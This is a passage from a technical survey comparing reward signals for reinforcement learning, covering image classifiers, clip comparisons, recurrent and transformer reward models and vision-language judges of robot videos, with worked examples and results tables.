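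Even with 97% accuracy, the classifier can wrongly report success in many failed attempts, because it labels an image at every time step and an attempt at inserting the memory card can last 100 steps. If it misclassified 1% of failure images as successes, independently of each other, 63% of failed attempts of that length would include at least one false success. Real errors aren't independent, because neighbouring frames look alike, but the example shows why Luo and colleagues collected extra images of the classifier's mistakes.

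*HACTS* (2025) uses the same approach to teach a robot to close a rubbish bin placed at random positions and angles, again with 200 positive and about 1,000 negative examples. *Dexterous Grasping with Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it because some kinds of success are hard to define with explicit rules. *PAKT* (2026) applies it to four assembly tasks, including inserting pegs and memory cards, and counts an image as a success only if the classifier's output exceeds 0.85. Some researchers now use a pretrained model in place of a person who signals success. In *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026), the model replaces someone pressing a key when a drawer is closed, an apple is picked up or a cube is stacked.

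In nearly all of these tasks, the robot puts an object in its place. The pan and Jenga tasks are the interesting ones because both need fast, precise motion.

A classifier that saw one still image at a time was enough to teach a robot to flip an object in a pan. The object makes half a turn and ends with its other side up, which a photograph can show, whereas the Hopper's backflip is a full turn that ends as it began. If the task had been to spin the object all the way round and catch it, the final image would have matched that of a robot that did nothing. The classifier also depends on the object starting with the same side up each time. If the starting side varied, a single image could not show whether the object had been flipped, because the answer would depend on how the attempt began, as with the mug that has to go back where the robot found it.

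The reward specified only the result, so nobody had to judge the motion. The policy received the robot's joint speeds, and it learned a fast movement because a slow one doesn't flip anything. When physics allows only a few ways of reaching a result, specifying the result is enough, which is probably why single images work for more robotics tasks than the backflip would suggest.

Each Jenga attempt lasted at most two seconds, and a person labelled it afterwards. The person saw the whole attempt, so this is trajectory-level feedback. But the criterion was that the block should be out and the tower still standing, which a photograph taken once everything had stopped moving would probably have shown.

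The robot also became faster without anyone judging its speed, because the discount factor makes earlier rewards count for more. On the memory-card task, γ was 0.97 and the robot acted ten times per second. The trained robot took 4.8 seconds on average, so its reward was discounted to 0.97⁴⁸ ≈ 0.23 at the start of the attempt. The robot that only imitated people took 8.3 seconds on average, which gives 0.97⁸³ ≈ 0.08. Finishing sooner therefore almost triples the return. On grasping tasks, Luo and colleagues added a separate term to the reward, a small penalty for each gripper action, to discourage needless opening and closing. An image classifier has no direct way to do this.

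Longer tasks needed some memory. Luo and colleagues had a robot assemble an IKEA shelf using separate policies for the two side panels and the top panel, each with its own classifier, and a hand-written script that moved the robot from one stage to the next. Like a reward machine, the script kept track of the current stage and therefore of which classifier applied. The robot completed the shelf in all 10 trials.

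*WoVR+* (2026) uses a similar arrangement for packing a phone. Its robots practise inside a world model, a network that predicts what the cameras would show, and a separate classifier supplies the reward for each stage of the packing. The classifiers use only the current images from three cameras. Once a classifier detects a success, the program latches the reward, using one bit of memory outside the reward model to keep it on even if a later image looks like a failure.

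## Experiments that compare single frames with clips

The researchers who taught robots with image classifiers didn't teach the same tasks with clips, so their success rates don't show whether clips would have worked better. Christiano and colleagues made a more direct comparison in 2017 by shortening their clips to a single time step.

### Clips cut to one step

The test was an ablation, which removes one part of a method to see how much it contributes. On the simulated robotics tasks, the full method compared clips of 15 to 60 time steps, while the "no segments" version compared single steps, each with one observation and one action. For both versions, a program judged 700 comparisons per task, always choosing the option with the higher total under the task's built-in reward, which the agent never saw. The researchers averaged the results over five runs.

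"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" reports large differences in performance between single steps and clips, and says that single steps would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results. Longer clips were generally significantly more helpful per clip but significantly less helpful per frame. If that holds for 60-step clips, comparing two clips is more useful than comparing two single steps, but less useful than 60 single-step comparisons.

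The amount of behaviour compared probably explains much of this. A set of 700 pairs of clips contains between 21,000 and 84,000 time steps, while 700 pairs of single steps contain only 1,400. But each comparison of clips gives one answer for all their steps, so the reward model learns less about each step.

Clips also produce fewer ties when rewards are rare. Suppose an Atari player scores one point on a random 2% of time steps. Two single steps have the same reward 96% of the time, while two clips of 25 steps, the length in the Atari experiments, have the same total only about 46% of the time. Christiano and colleagues say that comparing clips kept ties from ever making up a large majority of their data.

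The built-in rewards in the robotics tasks depend only on the current step and are at most quadratic in quantities such as positions and speeds. The reward model scored one step at a time in both versions, so it could have learned any of these rewards from enough single-step comparisons. The ablation therefore measures how much the model learns from each comparison, not whether clips can specify tasks that single steps can't.

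The answers in this test also came from a program that used the simulator's numbers, which include speeds, and not from people looking at still images. A person couldn't tell from two photographs which robot was running faster, so single frames would probably have done even worse with human judges.

### Rating time and clip length

A fair comparison also has to count the time people spend rating. Christiano and colleagues found that people needed a while to understand the situation in a short clip, while rating time for longer clips grew roughly linearly with clip length. They tried to use the shortest clips for which this linear relationship held. Shorter clips would have given people less information without saving much time. Their clips lasted one to two seconds, and people took three to five seconds on average to answer. In the Atari games, people often found longer clips easier to compare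 because single frames gave them less context.

Longer recordings seem to take much more time to compare. In a preliminary study for *FARPLS* (2024), a labelling system for robot trajectories, people compared 36 pairs of runs in which a robot arm picked up and placed an object. They took 15.4 minutes on average, or about 26 seconds per pair. But the task was also different, so clip length may not explain all of the extra time.

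Knox and colleagues varied segment length more systematically, from 1 to 20 steps, but used computer-generated answers. When those answers followed the regret model without noise, the researchers found no significant relationship between segment length and performance. They describe the information in longer segments as "harder to use", although it covers more of the agent's behaviour.

There doesn't seem to be a controlled study in which people judge the same behaviour at several clip lengths. The main evidence about human judges is still Christiano and colleagues' 2017 observation, which they reported without detailed figures.

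### When single steps did better

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, got a result that seems to contradict the ablation. They compared six kinds of simulated feedback in ten environments, including walking robots and driving. Four kinds used segments of up to 50 steps:

- ratings from 1 to 10
- comparisons of two segments
- demonstrations by an expert agent
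- corrections, in which the expert improves on a given segment

The other two kinds of feedback used single steps. A description assigns a number to one state-action pair, and a descriptive preference compares two such pairs. These two generally produced the best agents, although demonstrations did better for a swimming robot. When the researchers added noise, descriptions were also more robust than ratings or comparisons of segments.

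Metz and colleagues used about 10,000 labels for each kind of feedback, compared with 700 in 2017. They also chose the steps differently, grouping all the recorded steps into 10,000 clusters of similar ones and labelling the average of each cluster. The labels therefore summarised up to 500,000 steps, about 50 per cluster, whereas single steps taken straight from the recordings would have covered only a small part of the robot's behaviour.

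People would struggle to give this descriptive feedback because the average of 50 robot poses may be a pose the robot can't take, and they can't see the motor commands. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions are hard to collect in practice. Their hidden rewards were per-step functions, so the good results for single steps don't show whether single-step feedback works for tasks that depend on history.

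### Working out step rewards from a total

An agent can learn a reward for each step from labels that cover only whole runs. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, study an agent that receives a record of the states it visited and the actions it took, but only the sum of its rewards at the end of each run.

Suppose a mug earns x at each step off the coaster and y at each step on it. One run has three steps off the coaster and one on it, and its total is 0.4. Another has one step off and three on, and its total is 2.8. Then

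3x + y = 0.4

x + 3y = 2.8

Multiplying the second equation by 3 and subtracting the first gives 8y = 8, so y = 1 and x = −0.2. The two totals determine both step rewards only because the proportion of steps on the coaster differs between the runs. If every run had three steps off the coaster and one on it, the totals would determine only 3x + y.

Real totals are noisy, so the equations usually don't agree exactly. Efroni and colleagues use least squares, which chooses the rewards that minimize the sum of squared differences between predicted and observed totals. They add a penalty on large rewards to keep the estimates stable when there is little data. They prove that, with suitable exploration, the agent's accumulated loss compared with the best policy grows no faster than roughly the square root of the number of runs. With 100 times as many runs, the guaranteed limit on the average loss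 per run is about a tenth as high.

In another 2017 ablation, Christiano and colleagues fitted the reward model to the true total reward for each clip instead of to comparisons between clips. This worked much worse on the robotics tasks. They suggest the rewards varied too much in scale for the model to predict the totals well.

Two papers study feedback between these extremes. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) divides each run into equal segments and gives the agent either the total reward or a yes-or-no outcome for each. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026), the algorithm can choose where to cut a run after it ends, so segments can differ in length. Both papers still assume that each step has an underlying reward.

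The assumption that a run's score is the sum of its per-state rewards fails when order matters. Suppose a person gives a run 3.2 when the mug spends two steps off the coaster and then two on it, but 0 when the same states come in the opposite order. With a reward of −0.2 for each step off the coaster and 1 for each step on it, the predicted total is 1.6 for both runs. Least squares can't improve on this, because any additive reward on these states predicts the same total for both runs, and 1.6 is the average of the two scores.

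### Comparisons that an additive model cannot fit

Comparing clips doesn't solve this problem. The person who wants the mug left on whichever side of the table it started on prefers AA to AB and BB to BA. With equal numbers of both comparisons, an additive model learns r(A) = r(B) and predicts 50% for each, even if the person watched complete clips and always answered consistently.

Unbalanced data can make the result worse. If three quarters of the comparisons involve mugs that started on the left, the best fit is r(A) − r(B) = ln 3 ≈ 1.1. The model predicts 75% for AA over AB but only 25% for BB over BA. A robot trained on this reward would move every mug to the left, even though the comparisons favor leaving each mug where it started.

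Many methods still model a clip's reward as the sum of the rewards at each step. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) describes earlier work on learning from preferences as using a reward that depends on the current state and action.

Better judges don't remove the limit either. In *RLAF* (2025), the judge is an automaton that tracks the agent's progress through a series of subtasks, much as a reward machine does. One version ranks segments by how many subtasks the agent has completed and how far it is from the next. The paper proves that the agent can learn a nearly optimal policy for the history-dependent task, but only by assuming "reward expressivity", which presumably means that the learned reward can represent the task.

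In *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025) give the agent one grade for each run. Their method predicts that grade from a list of features of the whole run, instead of summing rewards over frames. One feature could be whether the mug ended where it started. This allows tasks that depend on history, but only if someone has included the relevant part of the history in the list. The best policy may also need memory. Searching for such a policy can take a great deal of computation, so the researchers suggest restricting the search to policies that use only the current state.

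### Giving the reward model some of the past

The simplest way to give a reward model information about motion is frame stacking, which treats several consecutive images as one input. Christiano and colleagues gave their Atari reward model four images of 84 by 84 pixels. At 15 images per second, the first and last are 0.2 seconds apart. If a ball moves four pixels to the right between consecutive images, the network can compute its speed as 60 pixels per second. They didn't run the single-frame ablation on Atari because even one step of input contained a short sequence.

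A stack of four images has no record of anything that happened more than 0.2 seconds ago, unless a trace of it is still on the screen. The score display is such a trace, and the researchers covered it with a black rectangle so that the agent couldn't infer the reward from it.

They suggested a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and updates an internal memory, for environments where the observations leave out more. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) analyses another option, a reward that depends on a belief, meaning a probability for each possible hidden state. For example, putting a rinsed mug on the coaster might earn 1 and putting an unrinsed one there 0. If past observations make it 80% likely that the robot has rinsed the mug, putting it on the coaster earns 0.8. The method needs a model of the environment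 to update the belief, and errors in that model carry over into the learned reward.

### Recurrent reward models

*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) describes recurrent networks trained on tasks that an additive model can't represent. The networks use multiple-instance learning, in which a program gets one label for a bag of items and learns what each item contributed. Here the bag is a run, the items are its time steps and the label is the run's total reward.

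The reward at each step depends on the state, the action and a hidden state h:

return = R(s₀, a₀, h₁) + R(s₁, a₁, h₂) + …

A second function updates h after every step. The researchers implemented it with an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that learns what to keep in memory and what to discard. They tried three designs:

| Design | How it produces a reward for each step |
|---|---|
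| Embedding space | Predicts the total so far after each step and takes the difference between consecutive predictions |
| Instance space | Predicts each reward from the memory and adds the rewards up |
| Instance space with a skip connection | Does the same, but also receives the current state and action directly |

Because of the skip connection, the memory only has to store the past, not the current step. For comparison, the researchers trained an additive network with no memory.

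In the Key task, an agent moves around a flat area and earns rewards in a treasure zone only after collecting a key from another zone. The observation contains the agent's position but not whether it has the key. The additive network's predicted totals had a mean squared error of 7.76, compared with 0.36 to 0.49 for the three LSTMs. The typical error was therefore about 2.8 points for the additive network and 0.6 to 0.7 for the LSTMs. A plot of the skip-connection design's memory showed separate groups for runs with and without the key, although no label recorded whether the agent had it.

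Two other tasks in the same area depend on time. In one, the treasure subtracts points for the first 50 steps and adds points afterwards, and in the other, it moves from side to side. In a fourth task, the treasure is worth more the longer the agent has spent in a charging zone. The fifth is a modified Lunar Lander game, in which a spacecraft has to land, stay on the pad for 50 steps, take off again and hover.

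The researchers then trained agents on the learned rewards and included the network's memory in the agents' observations. An agent in the Key task needs this information to decide where to go next. Agents that received the true reward but no information about the hidden state did poorly. In Lunar Lander, only agents trained with the skip-connection design reliably learned to hover. They outperformed agents that had the true reward and the true hidden state, perhaps because the learned memory was easier to use.

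These tasks show more clearly than the 2017 ablation why a reward model may need memory, because the additive network failed even though it had the same labels as the others. But the labels were exact totals calculated from formulas. The researchers also limited the memory to two numbers because they knew this was enough for every task. To test less reliable labels, they swapped some between runs. On nearly every measure, they had to swap at least 30% of the labels before the skip-connection design did as badly as the additive network did with correct labels.

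### Transformers trained on human comparisons

Kim and colleagues trained Preference Transformer on comparisons made by people. A transformer is the kind of network behind most language models, and its attention layers let the output for one step draw on information from other steps. The model scores a clip as

score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

The reward rₜ depends on every step up to t, so earlier events can affect it. The weights wₜ depend on the whole clip and add up to 1. They let a brief event dominate the score, which matters because people pay particular attention to striking moments. Suppose a robot earns 0.5 at each of 99 steps and −1 at the step where it falls over. With equal weights, the score is 0.485, and the fall makes almost no difference. If the fall has half the total weight, the score is −0.25.

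During training, the agent receives only rₜ, which the network computes from the most recent 100 steps, or three seconds in these experiments. A key collected ten seconds earlier would be outside this window, whereas an LSTM could in principle still retain information about it.

The researchers compared this model with an additive network and an LSTM. They made between 100 and 1,000 comparisons per dataset themselves, and also had a program make comparisons using the built-in rewards. The agents learned from fixed recordings scored by each model. In the table, a random agent scores 0 and an expert scores 100, except for the robot arm, where the numbers are success rates. All results are averages over eight runs per dataset.

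| Tasks | Source of answers | Additive | LSTM | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | People | 20 | 24 | 49 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze | Program | 26 | 39 | 50 |
| Hopping and walking | People | 62 | 71 | 84 |
| Hopping and walking | Program | 80 | 86 | 80 |
| Robot arm | People | 73 | 69 | 75 |
| Robot arm | Program | 77 | 73 | 78 |

The transformer's large lead over the additive model in the mazes isn't good evidence that people's preferences depend on history. The transformer still scored nearly twice as high when the program chose clips by adding up a reward for each step, as the additive model assumes. Kim and colleagues suggest that the transformer used the past to produce a reward that was easier to learn from. Memory alone doesn't explain the lead, because the LSTM also had memory and did little better than the additive model on people's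 answers.

In the hopping and walking tasks, the additive model matched the transformer on the program's answers and fell behind on people's. Most of that gap comes from one set of Hopper recordings, so these results are weaker evidence than they seem. On that set, the additive model averaged 12, with a standard deviation of 30 across runs, and the transformer averaged 85. On the other three datasets, the additive model averaged 79 and the transformer averaged 83.

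None of these benchmarks requires a reward with memory. Agents trained on the built-in per-step rewards scored 59 in the mazes, 84 in hopping and walking, and 79 with the robot arm, at least as high as the scores with any model that learned from people. The double backflip was the only task in the paper that Kim and colleagues chose because it seemed to need memory, and they reported no success rate for it.

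They also gave the policy the previous predicted reward as information about the past. This lowered the transformer's average from 49 to 38 in the mazes and from 84 to 77 in hopping and walking. They suspect the learning algorithm caused the drop, since its settings had been chosen for policies that use only the current state.

### Newer sequence models

PrefMMT, a 2025 successor, processes the states and actions as separate sequences, then combines them. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends PrefMMT with four copies of the part that combines the sequences. A small network takes the whole clip as input and sets the weight of each copy. This design is meant to handle disagreements between judges, since one may care most about steady movement and another about speed.

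They trained the models on comparisons by 100 crowd workers for the locomotion and maze tasks, and by 10 people for the robot-arm tasks. They also tested an additive model with a filter for unreliable answers. The scores are averages over five runs, on the same scales as before:

| Tasks | Additive | Additive with filter | PrefMMT | PrefMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running, hopping and walking | 60.7 | 67.3 | 77.4 | 84.3 |
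| Four-legged robot in a maze | 25.6 | 30.8 | 48.6 | 55.0 |
| Robot arm | 62.7 | 62.5 | 73.4 | 74.6 |

The relevant comparison here is between the additive model and PrefMMT, because PrefMoE differs from PrefMMT in how it handles disagreement. The difference is substantial in all three groups. Filtering the answers narrowed it in the first two, so noisy labels were part of the additive model's problem.

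The additive model had a success rate of 75.4% at closing a window, slightly better than the two transformers (74.4% and 73.8%). Yuan and colleagues explain that this movement varies little and that the judges hardly ever disagreed about it. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they suggest that reading sequences adds little on such a simple task.

A per-step reward can specify the task in the larger maze. The maze's built-in reward checks only whether the robot is close enough to the goal, and in Kim and colleagues' experiments an agent trained on that reward scored 49 on one of the maze's datasets. On the same dataset, PrefMoE scored 44.8 and the additive model scored only 6.4, because it failed to learn a good per-step reward from the crowd's answers. Yuan and colleagues argue instead that the mazes show a structural limitation of per-step rewards. In their view, a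 per-step model can't tell whether the robot is taking a good route, and cleaner labels wouldn't help.

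## Vision-language models judging images and videos

Most of the reward models described so far learned a single task from judgements about that task. A vision-language model, trained on large collections of images or videos with text, can judge a new task from a written description. Researchers can therefore compare how such models judge one image, two images or a whole video without collecting new human labels for each task.

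### One image and a sentence

The simplest method uses CLIP, a model that consists of an image network and a text network. Each turns its input into a long list of numbers, and training makes the lists similar when a caption belongs to an image. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used this similarity as a reward. At each step, a program renders an image of the simulated robot and computes

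reward = s · g

where s is the list for the image and g is the list for a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", both scaled to length 1. This is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction.

Much of an image's list describes things other than kneeling, such as the floor and the lighting. To reduce their influence, the researchers proposed a goal-baseline correction. It uses a second sentence, "a humanoid robot", whose list is b. Let p be the point closest to s on the line through b and g. Then

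reward = 1 − ½ × |αp + (1 − α)s − g|²

With α = 0, the reward is the plain similarity, and with α = 1 it depends only on how far the image lies along the line from "robot" to "robot kneeling".

For example, if the lists had three numbers, with the third describing the background, b could be (1, 0, 0) and g could be (0.6, 0.8, 0). An image of a standing robot gives (1, 0, 0), and an image of a kneeling robot in front of a strange background gives (0.36, 0.48, 0.8). Both have a plain similarity of 0.6 to g. With α = 1, the standing robot gets 0.6 again, but the kneeling robot projects to a point 80% of the way from b to g and gets 0.98.

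Rocamonde and colleagues tried eight tasks with a simulated humanoid. One of the researchers watched 100 runs per task and counted a run as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of it. The robot succeeded every time at kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It succeeded in 64% of runs at putting its hands on its hips, and never at crossing its arms or standing on one leg. These runs used the plain similarity as the reward. The correction made the reward for kneeling agree better with human labels, but it didn't help with the three tasks with failed runs.

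All eight tasks are poses, and even "standing up" only required the robot to be upright without falling, so the failures don't show anything about motion. The researchers suspect that CLIP couldn't distinguish crossed arms or hands on hips from ordinary standing, and that the robot's round feet may make it impossible to balance on one leg. More realistic colours in the images raised the success rate for kneeling from 36% to 91%, and the robot learned to kneel only with the largest of four CLIP models.

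A better image model could fix most of these problems, but a reward that depends on one image still couldn't specify a backflip. Rocamonde and colleagues suggested using video to go beyond goal states. Their method was an early one in a field that is now large. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods for judging robots with pretrained models.

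### Two images, or a memory of the first one

Two consecutive images show which way things are moving. *CLIP-Motion* (Dang and Edelkamp, 2023) modifies CLIP to take the images before and after an action as one input and match them to a named motion. For each task, a person writes an ordered list of motions that ends with the goal. The list for moving a puck is "reach the puck", "grasp it", "move it to the goal" and "puck near the goal". The reward is the matched motion's position in the list divided by the length of the list, so these four earn 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. An action that matches none of them earns 0.

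The researchers trained the model on 100,000 image pairs per task and tested it on six simulated robot-arm tasks. Agents learned better from this reward than from a CLIP model that compared single images with a description of the goal. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the second image, because the list of motions also rewarded intermediate steps. The image-based reward sometimes did much worse than a version that identified motions from the simulator's exact positions, because the network misidentified some motions.

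A motion such as "the torso turns backwards" could reward a backflip much as the rotation speed does in OpenAI's formula, though Dang and Edelkamp didn't try this. But two images aren't enough for a task that depends on earlier events. Moving the puck earns 0.75 whatever happened before. The method works because the arm can't move the puck without reaching it first. If the task were to rinse a mug and then put it on a coaster, the robot could skip the rinse and earn the full reward sooner.

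*Reward-Zero* keeps one piece of the past, the first image of the run. Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, give each frame a progress score

Φ = 0.7 × similarity(image, goal text) − 0.3 × similarity(image, first image)

The agent can then receive the change in Φ from one step to the next as its reward, as in potential-based shaping. The researchers also add a completion bonus, which rises steeply around Φ = 0.7. With their suggested settings, a robot that stops at exactly 0.7 receives a bonus of 0.25 at every step. The bonus isn't a difference between two potentials, so the guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged no longer applies.

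They tested the score on 24 frames from six simulated runs, each taken at a known stage of completion. Φ rose in 13 of the 18 steps from one stage to the next. It rose at every step in only two runs, but in all six it was higher at the end than at the start. Small objects were a problem, since a peg the robot had to insert was only about seven pixels long in CLIP's input. When the researchers added the score to hand-written rewards in training, a four-legged robot learned to walk to a target faster, but this doesn't show that the score could teach a task by itself.

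A robot needs to remember the first image to leave a mug on the side of the table where the mug started. But *Reward-Zero* penalises similarity to the first image, which is the opposite of what this task needs. It also penalises a finished backflip, because the backflip ends in the pose where it began.

### Recognising actions and tracking their order

Wybitul, Gunter and colleagues (2024), in *ViSTa Dataset*, tested whether vision-language models could judge tasks that can't be judged from the final image alone. They collected over 4,000 videos from a simulated home, the real world and the game Minecraft. The videos have eight levels of difficulty, and a video's level is the number of actions it contains. For each video, a model scored several descriptions. The researchers standardised the scores and took the description with the highest standardised score as the model's answer.

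| Model | Frames per video | How it scored a description |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32 | Averaged the frames' lists of numbers and compared the result with the text |
| ViCLIP | 8 | Encoded the frames together as a video and compared the result with the text |
| GPT-4o | 16 | Described each frame in words, then compared those notes with the text |

Level 1 tests recognition. All three models were good at identifying objects. CLIP and ViCLIP did worse on properties, such as whether a lamp was on, and poorly on actions. GPT-4o was much better at simple actions but had trouble with longer ones, such as heating an apple by putting it in a microwave, switching the microwave on, waiting and taking the apple out.

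At the higher levels, some sets consist of videos that show the same actions in different orders. In one video, a person puts a fork in a sink, turns the water on and picks the fork up. In another, they pick up the fork, put it back and then turn the water on. On these sets, CLIP and ViCLIP scored barely above a baseline that always gives the most common answer. GPT-4o did clearly better, but its score began to fall after four actions and had dropped to about half by eight.

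CLIP couldn't have tracked the order of the frames, because the average of 32 frames is the same in any order. An additive reward on still images has the same limit. CLIP can distinguish two orders of events only when they produce different images. In the fork example, only the first video shows someone lifting the fork out while the water is running.

GPT-4o's decline is harder to interpret because recognition errors also accumulate as the number of actions grows. A model that identified each action correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, would get every action right in 66% of four-action videos and 43% of eight-action videos. Its score could therefore fall by a third without the model getting worse at tracking order.

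On the other multi-action sets, where the descriptions differ in the actions themselves, CLIP kept most of its performance up to level 8. A judge can therefore seem to follow a long sequence when it only recognises what is in it.

### Temporal order in 2026

These scores are from 2024, and newer models are much stronger, but in recent tests, models still judge order less reliably than content. *IsoVRBench*, by Li, He and colleagues (2026), tests reward models for AI-generated video. One of its tests cuts a video into six segments and rearranges them so that none stays in its place. The judge scores both versions and should prefer the original. People preferred the original every time. The best of nine specialised reward models preferred it 60.8% of the time, and six scored below 50%, partly because the test counts ties as errors.

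Two general models, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 58.9% and 57.1%. When the second video instead came from a weaker video generator, they preferred the better video 85.5% and 82.6% of the time. They saw only eight frames of each video, but giving them more frames didn't improve their judgments of order. Neither is among the strongest models of 2026, so these results are better evidence about commonly used judges than about the best available ones.

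The way researchers ask for a judgement also matters. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Judging Temporal Relations*, tested the same model on the same pairs of events in three ways:

| Question | Correct on order |
|---|---|
| Which event happened first? | 64% |
| Which of these two claims about the order is right? | 62% |
| Is this claim right? (each claim scored separately) | 52% |

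In all three formats, the model was right more than 90% of the time about which events had occurred. A simple classifier could also read some information about the order of events from the model's internal activity, more reliably than the model's own scores reflected it.

The problem arises partly because some videos get higher scores than others whatever the claim. Suppose the true and false claims about one video score 3.2 and 2.8, and those about another score 1.2 and 0.8. The true claim scores higher for each video, but the false claim about the first video scores higher than the true claim about the second. Choi and colleagues trained models on comparisons between claims about the same video, where this difference cancels out, and the models' scores for single claims became more accurate. This is another reason to collect comparisons instead of scores.

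Shuffling a video's frames is a simple way to measure how much a model uses their order. *Watch, Don't Glance* (2026) tested three models on the same 16 frames in the correct order and in random order. Excluding questions about an on-screen clock, the models scored 9.9, 8.9 and 1.8 percentage points higher with the correct order. In *Moment-Video* (2026), shuffling lowered three open models' accuracy by 7.9, 2.4 and 5.2 points. The first fell from 27.3% to 19.4%, losing more than a quarter of its accuracy. On a subset of the questions, removing the frames that showed the decisive event lowered the same models' accuracy more, by 7.7 to 15 points.

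High scores on video benchmarks are weak evidence of temporal understanding without this kind of check. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) notes that models can answer many video questions from the text, from a single frame or from shuffled frames. *What's the Catch?* (2026) cites two studies in which shuffling the events left scores on several supposedly temporal benchmarks largely unchanged.

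### Video reward models for robots

In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model for robot arms on more than a million trajectories from 21 types of robot, along with videos of people. Robometer gives each frame a progress score from 0 to 1 and a success score. It also compares two whole videos and picks the one in which the task is done better.

For successful demonstrations, the target for progress is the fraction of the video that has passed, so frame 6 of 8 should score 0.75. *Large Reward Models* (2026) describes the same kind of labelling for videos from 24 sources. This method needs no human labels, but it doesn't work for a failed attempt, whose last frame may show no progress.

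The comparisons also let Robometer learn from failures. The researchers labeled each comparison automatically, using three rules: a success ranks above a failure at the same task, a video of the requested task ranks above a video of another task, and a video that runs forwards ranks above a copy in which part of it runs backwards.

To measure the effect, the researchers compared the model's final scores with the true ranking of failed, partly successful and successful attempts. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if every pair is in the right order and −1 if every pair is reversed. The last column converts τ into a share of pairs, assuming no ties.

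| Training | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Progress scores only | 0.31 | 66% |
| Plus comparisons, without failed attempts | 0.54 | 77% |
| Plus comparisons, with failed attempts | 0.64 | 82% |

All three versions had access to the same frames, so the improvement came from better training labels. It doesn't mean that comparisons let the model represent new kinds of task.

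On a real robot arm, training with Robometer's reward raised the success rate on a one-stage task from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes. An earlier model, RoboReward, reached 55%. With 20 test trials each, the difference is 17 successes against 11, which could be luck. On a two-stage task, Robometer reached 70% and RoboReward 20%, or 14 successes against 4, which is harder to attribute to luck.

The most thorough current test is in the survey by Liang, Lin and colleagues, which tested 27 judges on 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks. Annotators marked when the robot achieved each part of a task and when it undid that part, for example by knocking over a shelf after putting books on it. The test checks whether a judge's score rises and falls at the right moments. About nine in ten of the changes are rises, so a judge that always predicts a rise is usually right. Accuracy on the falls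 is therefore more informative.

| Judge | What it sees | Predicted falls that were real | Real falls it caught | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Whole video in order | 74% | 24% | 0.37 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Two frames | 33% | 36% | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Whole video in order | 70% | 24% | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Two frames | 26% | 33% | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Whole video in order | 69% | 20% | 0.31 |
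| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Two frames | 29% | 38% | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Shuffled frames | 17% | 42% | 0.24 |
| Robometer | Video up to the current frame | 18% | 26% | 0.21 |

F1 combines the two percentages and is high only if both are. The best value for any judge was 0.37, so no current judge detects lost progress reliably. The three general models raised fewer false alarms but missed more real losses of progress when they saw the whole video than when they compared two frames. Gemini had the lowest of its three F1 scores with shuffled frames, although the prompts differed too. Overall, two frames worked about as well as a whole video, probably because progress is usually lost in a brief event, like dropping a cup.

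A common measure of progress scores hides this weakness because it checks how closely a judge's scores follow elapsed time in successful videos. Robometer gets 0.83 out of 1 on this measure, but a clock that ignores the video would get 1. When a robot failed or lost progress, nearly two thirds of the judges tended to follow elapsed time more closely than the state of the task.

Judges were better at ranking complete attempts. GPT-6.1 Sol and two others picked the most complete attempt at least three quarters of the time, compared with less than half for a random choice. Mistakes about the goal were harder to notice while the robot was working. If a robot neatly puts an object in the wrong place, a judge that doesn't check the instruction will mistake this for progress. Judging order more accurately wouldn't fix this error, because it comes from failing to apply the task description.

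No judge in the test could report that the camera view showed too little to judge the task. When the view contained no evidence about the task, most of the judges that compared two frames still reported progress.

### When one score per frame isn't a per-frame signal

Robometer gives each frame its own score, but each score depends on that frame and all earlier ones. It is therefore not a per-frame signal in the sense used here, and belongs with the recurrent reward models and Preference Transformer. By contrast, CLIP's averaging method in ViSTa gives one score for a whole video but can't use the order of the frames.

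When a general model processes the whole video before scoring each frame, its score for an early frame can depend on what happens later. This can help with labelling recordings, but a robot can't use such scores while it is still acting.

In principle, Robometer could reward a robot for leaving a mug where it found it, since the model's input always includes the first frame. Its training does little to teach it this, because the targets mostly reward moving forwards through a demonstration. The robot tests above don't show whether it would work, because none of them requires exactly this kind of memory.

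The number of frames also limits what a model can judge. Robometer trains on eight frames per video. If it also uses eight evenly spaced frames to score an eight-second run, they are about 1.1 seconds apart. The Hopper could take off, turn over and land between two of them, and both frames would show it standing upright.

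## Language models and agents, whose current state can contain the whole history

A language model writing an answer usually doesn't need the extra bit of memory that a robot needs when it has to rinse a mug before putting it on a coaster, because the model's input at each step is all the text so far. In the standard description, set out in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026), the state is the prompt plus every token (a word or part of a word) written so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the same text with that token added. The latest token alone would be a poor state. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) gives the example of "brown", which carries too little of the history for the process to be Markov.

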